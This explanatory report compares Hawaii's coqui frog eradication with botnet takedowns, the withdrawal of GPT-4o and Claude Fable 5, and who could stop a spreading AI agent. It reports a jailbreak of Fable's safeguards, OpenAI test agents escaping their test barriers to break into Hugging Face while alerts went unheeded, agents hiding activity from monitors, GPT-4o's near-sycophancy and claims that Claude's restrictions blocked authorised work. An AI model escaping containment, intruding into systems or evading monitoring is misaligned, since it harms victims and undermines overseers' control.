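At Wahiawa, crews divided the land into segments and sprayed citric acid, and the frogs were gone by 2007. The land belonged to the army, the state and private owners, and the Oahu Invasive Species Committee coordinated the work. Eradication can therefore succeed under divided ownership if one body coordinates it.

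On Kauai the tenant and the landowner cooperated. USDA crews greatly reduced the population, but it recovered when nobody returned to spray. Later teams cleared undergrowth and sprayed repeatedly. The last frogs survived on private property that the state did not enter. The Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources' *New Technology to Curb Invasive Coqui on Oʻahu* (2024) still lists Kauai among the islands where control continues.

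The comparison supports the argument for acting while a population is small, but the islands also differed in other ways. Hawaii Island had more introductions, large areas of wet lowland forest and many of the nurseries from which frogs reached the other islands. Crews on Oahu and Kauai also had far more money for each infested acre. In 2006 the legislature gave each of those islands $50,000, or about $3,300 an acre, while Hawaii Island received $1.8 million, or about $260 an acre. The Oahu campaign did not begin especially early, and it succeeded on a small site after a usable chemical had become available.

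Maui's eradication effort ran short of money near the end. Around 2010 officials thought $800,000 a year could clear the island, where the last large population occupied about 220 acres of Maliko Gulch. Storms destroyed the gulch's sprinkler system in 2014 and nobody replaced it. According to Civil Beat's *Coqui Frogs* (2026), the local invasive species committee estimated in 2020 that eradication would cost $64 million over ten years, eight times as much per year as the earlier estimate, but it never received close to that amount. Its coqui crew shrank from 17 people in 2020 to one at the end of 2024, partly because of low pay. By 2026 the crew had grown back to only five, and the frogs occupied about 5,000 acres.

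### The position in 2025 and 2026

Sources usually put Hawaii Island's infested area at more than 60,000 acres, almost the same as in 2008, so the figure may be out of date. The change is clearer on Oahu, which has lost its coqui-free status.

Residents reported frogs in Waimanalo, on the island's windward side, in February 2021. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Citric acid treatment plan in the works for invasive coqui frogs* (2022) reports that a year later, efforts to remove them had had little success in a deep ravine owned by three public bodies. A volunteer task force began work only in September 2024. It caught 3,847 frogs by hand in its first two years, according to Maui Now's *Coqui Frog Task Force marks two years with over 3,800 frogs hand-captured* (2026). Over the same period, the Waimanalo population grew to cover about 275 acres. At even a tenth of the density reported on Hawaii Island,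 that area would hold some 55,000 frogs.

Two other populations are established at Kuliouou and in Palolo Valley. The Kuliouou population covered 13 acres in 2024, on slopes too steep to reach on foot, so the state tried to spray citric acid from drones. By October 2026 the drones had not produced the results it wanted. State specialists said the Palolo infestation was getting worse (Harriman-Pote, 2026, *Pālolo Valley sees rapid spread of invasive coqui frogs*). *Coqui Frogs* (Heaton, 2026) reports that officials there have given up on elimination and now aim only to keep the frogs inside the valley. The National Guard joined the effort in November (Heaton, 2026, *Bring In The Cavalry*). *If Bad Bunny Can Love Coqui Frogs, So Can We* (Eyre, 2026) suggests that Hawaii may have to learn to live with the frogs.

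### A lead agency, emergency funds and approved methods

Hawaii first tried coordination through its Invasive Species Council, which brings together the heads of agencies that each handle part of the problem. In April 2024 the Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources, the agriculture department and the University of Hawaii signed the *Interagency Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which set the goal of containing and eradicating every new coqui infestation. The retreat in Palolo came two and a half years later.

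Moore (2025) reports in *Hawaii's growing pest crisis, is a stronger plan needed?* that some people wanted a single biosecurity chief. Legislators instead added biosecurity to the agriculture department's name, and by mid-2026 the department was taking control of nearly all the state's invasive species work. It is too soon to judge the result. A lead agency settles who is responsible, but it may still put other pests ahead of coqui frogs. In 2026 the department was concentrating on coconut rhinoceros beetles and little fire ants, and its director warned the county committees not to count on their usual funding.

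A standing emergency fund would let crews start without waiting for the legislature, but an agency must also be able to spend it. In 2024 the legislature provided $10 million for invasive species, including $670,000 for 44 new posts. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported early the next year that the department had spent none of the $670,000.

State and federal agriculture officials produced a response plan when the rhinoceros beetle appeared on Oahu in 2013, but Civil Beat (2025) reports that the beetle has since reached every main island except Molokai. The Sierra Club of Hawaiʻi's *What Emergency?* blames the agriculture department for failing to regulate in time, which suggests that money and a plan are not enough without enforceable rules on moving infested material.

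The evidence from the frogs is more encouraging on approved methods. Crews cleared Wahiawa and seven populations on Maui mainly with citric acid, which needed no emergency permit. Hardly anyone used caffeine during the year it was legal, so approval has to come with workable conditions. The method must also suit the terrain, as the drone trials at Kuliouou show.

No study separates the effects of the three reforms. The successes usually combined several of them, as when California sprayed quickly against the medfly at Stockton. On Guam, sustained spending on inspections has helped keep the brown tree snake from invading other islands, but this does not show how quickly an agency can eradicate an invasion that has already begun.

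## Removing malicious software from other people's computers

Removing botnets is the closest existing practice to eradicating a spreading digital population. A botnet is a network of private computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Police can seize the servers that send the instructions, but the software stays on the infected computers. To remove it, somebody has to send commands to computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, much as Florida's crews had to enter gardens to reach citrus trees.

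In the cases with the clearest dates, American judges approved operations to remove malicious software within about a day. Investigation and cooperation between countries took far longer. The table compares four operations.

| | Coreflood | Emotet | Exchange web shells | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Active from 2002 | Active from 2014 | Flaws announced in March 2021 | Control server found in September 2023 |
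| Court order or police action | April 2011 | January 2021 | April 2021 | August 2024 |
| Legal basis | Civil restraining order | Police action against servers in several countries | Search warrant | Nine search warrants |
| Infected machines | Hundreds of thousands | About 1.6 million | Hundreds | About 4,258 in the US |
| What remained | The software itself, on most machines | Other malware that Emotet had installed | Unpatched flaws and any deeper intrusion | Infections outside the US |

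### Stop commands for Coreflood

Coreflood recorded what people typed, and thieves used it to empty bank accounts. Krebs on Security (2011), a news site about computer crime, reports that it had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* puts the total at more than two million over nearly a decade.

On 11 April 2011, prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unidentified people for fraud and illegal interception of communications. The court issued a temporary restraining order the next day. The government seized five servers that controlled the malicious software Coreflood and put substitutes in their place. Infected computers routinely contacted these servers for instructions, and the substitutes sent those in the United States a command to stop running Coreflood. The software started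 again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitutes had to keep sending the command. Seizing the servers alone would have left Coreflood running and collecting passwords.

Officials were cautious about removing the software as well as stopping it. The head of the nonprofit that ran the substitute servers told Krebs on Security that the government "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit". Owners could opt out of the stop command, and the FBI would remove the software only with their written consent. By June the FBI had cleaned about 19,000 PCs, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011).

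The main objection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Its technology director, Chris Palmer, was glad to see the botnet go but called the method "very dangerous" in iTnews' *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble*. He had some reason to worry, because the infected machines included computers at hospitals, airports and a police department, where a faulty command could have done serious harm. But one hospital network, with about 2,000 infected computers, told the FBI that the order had helped, because once Coreflood stopped running, staff could repair the damage without also rushing to stop the loss of data.

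The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reported that daily signals from infected computers fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States within ten days. They also fell by more than 75 percent abroad, where the substitute servers sent no stop commands, so most of the decline probably had another cause. After the seizure, the criminals could not issue new versions of Coreflood, which let antivirus companies catch up, and Microsoft released a removal tool that week. The stop commands protected people's passwords in the meantime, but the seizure probably did more to clean the machines.

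### A police update for Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as malware aimed at banks, and its operators later sold access to infected computers to other criminals. The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021. Fewer than 3 percent were in the United States, so an American court order could have dealt with only a small share of the infections. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part in the operation against it, including Canada and Ukraine.

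Police gained access to Emotet's servers some time after 1 April 2020, according to CPO Magazine, and spent up to nine months preparing. In January 2021 police outside the United States, working with the FBI, replaced Emotet on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers, including computers in many other countries, downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

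The update also triggered an uninstall on 25 April on roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The FBI had removed Coreflood with written consent from only 19,000 computers in about two months.

German police used part of the three months before the uninstall to gather evidence from more than 50,000 infected systems. The uninstall routine removed only Emotet, so any other malware that criminals had installed through it remained on the computers. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the security company Malwarebytes remarked on the "thorniness" of police distributing code through a botnet. This concern is more serious than it was with Coreflood, because the police changed software on computers in countries whose courts may never have considered the plan.

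### Exchange servers and PlugX

In March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The hackers had left web shells, small scripts that let them back in. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint warning on 10 March. Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, but the FBI found hundreds still in place at the end of the month.

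A magistrate in Houston then authorised the FBI to remove the web shells, and it did so on 13 April, about five weeks after the warning. Agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand or obtain their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*, though it tried to notify them afterwards. Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021) described removal without advance notice as possibly unprecedented, at least on this scale. The FBI had good reason to hurry, because these owners had not acted on a month of public warnings and hackers could return at any time. But agents did not repair the flaws or search for hackers who had moved deeper into a network, so an owner who ignored the notice remained exposed.

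PlugX took longer, mainly because the investigation began abroad. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used it to control Windows computers. Courthouse News reports that Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the hackers' control server in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The FBI tested the commands that would make PlugX delete itself. In August 2024, 11 months after Sekoia's discovery, it obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.

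According to the Justice Department, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The government did not disclose the operation publicly until that month, so outsiders had no chance to object while it was under way. Internet providers then passed notices to the owners.

### One judge for many districts

The Exchange and PlugX warrants relied on a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before the change, a magistrate could generally authorise searches only within their own judicial district. The country has 94 districts, and the Justice Department argued that a botnet investigation might need simultaneous applications in all of them. In 2013 a Texas magistrate also refused a remote search because investigators did not know where the computer was, according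 to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*.

Since 1 December 2016, one magistrate has been able to authorise remote searches in other districts in two situations:

1. Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is.
2. Hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts, as they do with most large botnets.

The Supreme Court adopted the change to Rule 41 in April 2016, and Congress did not block it. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes a three-year review process. That is the longest purely legal delay in any of these cases, but it happened only once, and later operations benefited from the new rule.

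Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2016), argued that the change conflicted with the Fourth Amendment for much the same reason as Florida's county-wide garden warrants: one warrant could now cover millions of computers, including those of crime victims. The ACLU also warned, according to the ABA Journal, that investigators could apply in one district after another until they found a favourable judge. CDT objected that searches could reach computers abroad, bypassing the treaties under which governments ask each other for evidence.

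Google and several members of Congress also had doubts. *New rules on warrants for online devices divide officials* (Abdollah, 2016) reports fears that government hacking on this scale would have unintended consequences.

Defenders replied that the rule change affected only which judge could hear an application. One of them noted in The Cipher Brief that investigators must still show probable cause and identify what they want to search. This is a fair answer to the claim that the rule removed judicial control, but it does not settle how precisely a warrant must describe thousands of machines. Later operations have been narrower than critics feared. The government says the PlugX commands collected no content from the infected computers, though owners would find that hard to check.

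### Conficker and the limits of cooperation

The Conficker worm, a self-spreading program, appeared in late 2008 and by some estimates infected up to 15 million computers (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). Researchers at first shared data privately, with little coordination. They did not agree on the need for a wider effort until December, when the worm had already reached millions of machines (*Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*).

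The Conficker Working Group brought together security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses. Computers infected with Conficker looked for updates at large numbers of web addresses, so the group had to persuade registries in many countries to stop the malware's author from registering them. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates the address system.

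A later review, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the group had kept the worm's author from taking control of the botnet but could not clean the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. In the terms used for invasive species, this was containment but not eradication. Millions of computers still had the worm in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011).

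Faster coordination might have reduced infections but probably would not have ended them. The group was a voluntary alliance with no general power to access private computers, and American authorities did not send stop commands to a botnet until the Coreflood case in 2011. Clean-up depended on millions of owners, many of whom presumably did not know their computers were infected. Coqui frogs had spread in Hawaii under similar conditions, with several agencies involved and none able to act everywhere.

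### Operations in 2026

Police now enter private machines more readily than they did in 2011. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, against a Russian military intelligence unit that had been breaking into home and office routers since at least 2024. The FBI sent commands to compromised routers across the United States to collect evidence, restore the proper settings and block the route the Russians had used to get in. In the Exchange case, the FBI had left that last step to owners. Owners can undo the changes by resetting the router.

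In June an international operation removed the SocGholish malware from websites built with WordPress. The Dutch police report that 14,971 sites are now clean and say they have notified the owners. According to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026), investigators also disinfected 2,488 computers worldwide using a technique developed by Canadian police.

Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania helped disrupt Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, on 31 August. Its infected computers passed commands directly to one another, so police had no central server to seize. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike cut off more than 15,000 computers after long technical study, in its most complex takeover yet. Finding and cleaning the machines had only begun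 at that point, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*.

The most recent case also shows that much can remain after a successful operation. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), published on 12 November, reports that officials removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers with a court's permission. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and had given criminals a way into at least 44 American organisations, which lost about $28.8 million. Greig (2026), in *DOJ*, describes the removal as part of a wider operation against 235 servers. But officials relied largely on internet providers and response teams to alert the owners of the infected computers.

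### Why the courts moved quickly

Botnet operators rarely contest these orders, because they would have to identify themselves and risk arrest. None of the Coreflood defendants appeared in court, although the government had emailed them the papers and the case had made international news. The owners of infected computers usually learn of an operation only after it is over. Prosecutors can also apply in secret. They did so in April 2017 against the operator of the Kelihos botnet, and the court issued its order in *United States v. Levashov* (2017) a day later.

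Fast approval is weak evidence that the objections lacked merit, since the judge often heard only the government's side. The public record also overrepresents successful applications, because officials announce the operations that work, while a refusal may stay sealed. The Texas decision of 2013 may therefore not be the only refusal.

The law can also cause delay before anyone goes to court. The head of the nonprofit in the Coreflood case said people had argued for such powers "for a long time" before the government used them. Before the 2016 change, the Justice Department complained that legal gaps could stop a botnet clean-up before it started. The department wanted wider powers, so it had a motive to exaggerate, but the Texas refusal shows that the problem was real. Legal uncertainty may account for some of the nine years that Coreflood ran before the court acted, though it is impossible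 to say how many.

These cases also moved quickly because almost nobody wanted to keep the software. An order against an AI agent running on rented or private machines could meet more resistance if customers relied on the agent.

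## Two AI models withdrawn and restored: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

Customers objected when two companies withdrew popular AI models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government. GPT-4o returned to paying users within about a day and Fable 5 after 19 days. Commercial and political pressure brought both models back, and lawsuits played little part.

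Both models were hosted models, not spreading agents. Hosted models run only on computers that the developer or a contracted provider controls, so the developer can cut off every user centrally. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy can run. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights, so they could restore the models almost as easily as they had withdrawn them, whereas nobody can restore a felled olive tree.

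### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched its successor, GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back and that some users had become attached to it.

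According to OpenAI (2026), these users said that they needed more time to move some of their work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Needing more time was a reason to postpone the removal. Their preference for GPT-4o was a reason to keep it permanently or to make its successors more like it, and OpenAI chose to change the successors. It adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

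Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. The warmth they missed was also GPT-4o's most criticised trait, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had called one version so agreeable that it was close to sycophantic. This time OpenAI did not give way. It reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people with free accounts, it understates the demand, because they could no longer choose the model. But the company was probably risking far fewer subscriptions than in August, and it had given two weeks' notice and prepared a replacement.

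When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available to software developers, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to restore the model or to retire it. The company attributes the return to customers' feedback and the retirement to low use and better alternatives.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

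Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off all of them that evening.

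An official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model off the market for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would have that effect. This is plausible, since officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it is an inference about their motives.

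### The dispute over the evidence

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government published no detailed case. The fullest public account of its reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reports a second worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Another official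 told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

Anthropic replied on the first evening that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks affect every company's models, so a government that withdrew a model over one would have to stop nearly all new releases.

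According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could also write the code that exploited the one flaw. If these results are right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead.

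Anthropic ran these tests while its best product was off the market, so it had a strong interest in the result. But outside specialists mostly agreed with the company, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. According to the Cato Institute, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told the Wall Street Journal that this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers.

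The tests could not establish whether the same jailbreak might also unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic bases its answer on the design of Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got only slightly past them. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

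### How Fable and Mythos came back

Anthropic negotiated with officials daily for two weeks instead of suing, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the department let it restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to the news site Semafor. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, probably because the government knew exactly who would use it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

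Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The restored Fable is slightly more restrictive, because its new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

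Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic had applied to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. The risk that officials might turn off its models at any time could have obstructed it too. Rozenshtein observes that the government did not want a long ban to weaken confidence in the American AI industry.

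Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada that makes legal technology, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The suit may have added pressure, but it was probably not decisive. The government first relaxed the order only three days later, after two weeks of talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to adequate safeguards and Anthropic's commitments.

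### Export law as a way to shut down a model

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials often use such letters to stop sales of chip technology to specific buyers in China. Before this, they had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

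The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals except lawful US residents and named no military use.

The department also had to treat using Fable as an export. Under its rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may be exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

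Its best reply would probably be that access to the model gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a rival on the answers. The law review essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it.

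Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. However, he wrote the day before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

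Many critics objected more to the procedure than to the idea of such a power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". The department had published no criteria for withdrawing a model, and the Atlantic Council found no clear way for a company to appeal. The Cato Institute added that the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government, and that other companies with similar models received no letter.

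The Atlantic Council recommends that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless they have new evidence. A written finding might have changed this case, because Anthropic could have answered it point by point. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the controls lasted only 18 days. Members of Congress have since proposed shutdown statutes.

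Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft their own standard for scoring jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. The standard would not bind the government, though, and companies that sell AI models have an interest in low scores.

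### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Another dispute shows how long a court challenge might have taken. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and on 26 February 2026 it refused. On 4 March it received two letters labelling it a supply-chain risk. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing, each letter relied on a different statute. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, with opposite results.

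| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge paused the label | 8 April: court refused to pause the label |
| Main decision | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Judge put her ruling on hold for seven days to allow an appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

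The Californian judge, Rita Lin, wrote in March that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that she thought the measures were meant to punish the company for its views. The government appealed her injunction on 2 April, according to a court filing by the trade association TechNet (2026). In August Lin found the label was unconstitutional retaliation, and that the Pentagon had misread the statute and skipped required procedures (Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026)).

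Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority of the appeals court in Washington took a different view, holding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic favoured more regulation of AI. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block authorised work. Lin had rejected a similar argument about sabotage, finding no legitimate basis for it.

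The courts have therefore struck down only one of the two labels. The decision in Washington lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

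Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 22 days after it received the letters, and she then put it on hold for a week. If a challenge to the Fable order had moved at the same pace, an injunction would have taken effect on 11 July, ten days after Fable was restored. Judges can act faster in an emergency, but they can also decline to help, as the Washington court did in April even though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On this evidence, negotiating was sensible.

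The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the cases continued. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the change by June. Lin's August ruling did not require it to use Claude again, and the Washington court ruled more than three weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude from its own systems, whereas Anthropic had cut off every user of Fable in one evening.

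### Whether the Fable order was a mistake

Users of GPT-4o and Fable could only shorten shutdowns that had already begun. In Florida, by contrast, judges stopped crews from cutting down trees while citrus canker kept spreading through gardens. Fable was offline and could do no harm while Anthropic and the government argued, so the delay hurt Anthropic and its customers. This gave the company a strong reason to offer concessions.

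The order was probably out of proportion to the evidence that became public. The reported jailbreak produced little that weaker models could not, and the government took no action against those models. Some critics suspected a grudge, and Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. An order to block the reported technique by a set date would have dealt with the known problem with much less disruption.

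Officials can reply that they had asked for that. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, the company bears some responsibility for what followed. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and no independent body has established what each side said in the hours before the letter. The safeguards had also failed to block something they were supposed to block, and Anthropic fixed the problem only after the order.

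At least one official had expected the controls to last only a few weeks, so their early end does not prove that they were a mistake either. But that official thought the government needed time to strengthen its own defences, while the known conditions for lifting the order concerned Anthropic's conduct, so the lifting seems more like part of a bargain than the end of a planned pause.

The dispute over Fable led the government to lift its controls but did not settle whether they had been justified. In the apple moth case, a court enforced a legal requirement and a scientific committee checked the officials' predictions. Neither happened for Fable before the government lifted the controls. The department admitted no error and could send another company the same kind of letter. Anthropic was valued at nearly a trillion dollars and had daily access to officials, so a smaller developer might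 have waited much longer.

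## Who could order a spreading AI agent stopped

Anthropic could shut down Claude Fable 5 in one evening because it was a hosted model. An agent that had spread to other people's machines would be harder to stop. The closest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models, working as agents, got past the barriers around the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

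Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The times of the first and last actions against Hugging Face come from its own reconstruction, which noze describes in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action against Hugging Face |
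| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models |

Nearly all the delay in stopping the agents came from not noticing the problem. They had been able to reach the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert came. OpenAI then began stopping the tests within six hours and worked out its part in the attack the next day.

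OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June an alert led its staff to unusual activity in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

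Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems without knowing who was behind it. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used. Agents kept running in OpenAI's tests for another six days. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked because the attacker had used them.

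Neither company describes any lawsuit or dispute over authority that slowed the response. OpenAI ran the tests and owned the models, so it needed nobody's permission to stop them. This makes the incident weak evidence of how well the law would work against an operator who refused to act. Although OpenAI was willing to act, a complete shutdown took much longer than the first stop. Its staff reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

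### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published by Brown University in October, examines what American officials could do about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. It sets out six increasingly drastic steps, most of which private companies control.

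1. **Monitoring.** The developer, or the deployer that runs the model in its own product, watches for signs of trouble. This fails if the agent hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or a cloud provider cuts the agent's network access and cancels its passwords and accounts. The agent may hold others that nobody knows about.
3. **Shutting down the model.** Only the developer can do this, and copies may already be running on machines it does not control.
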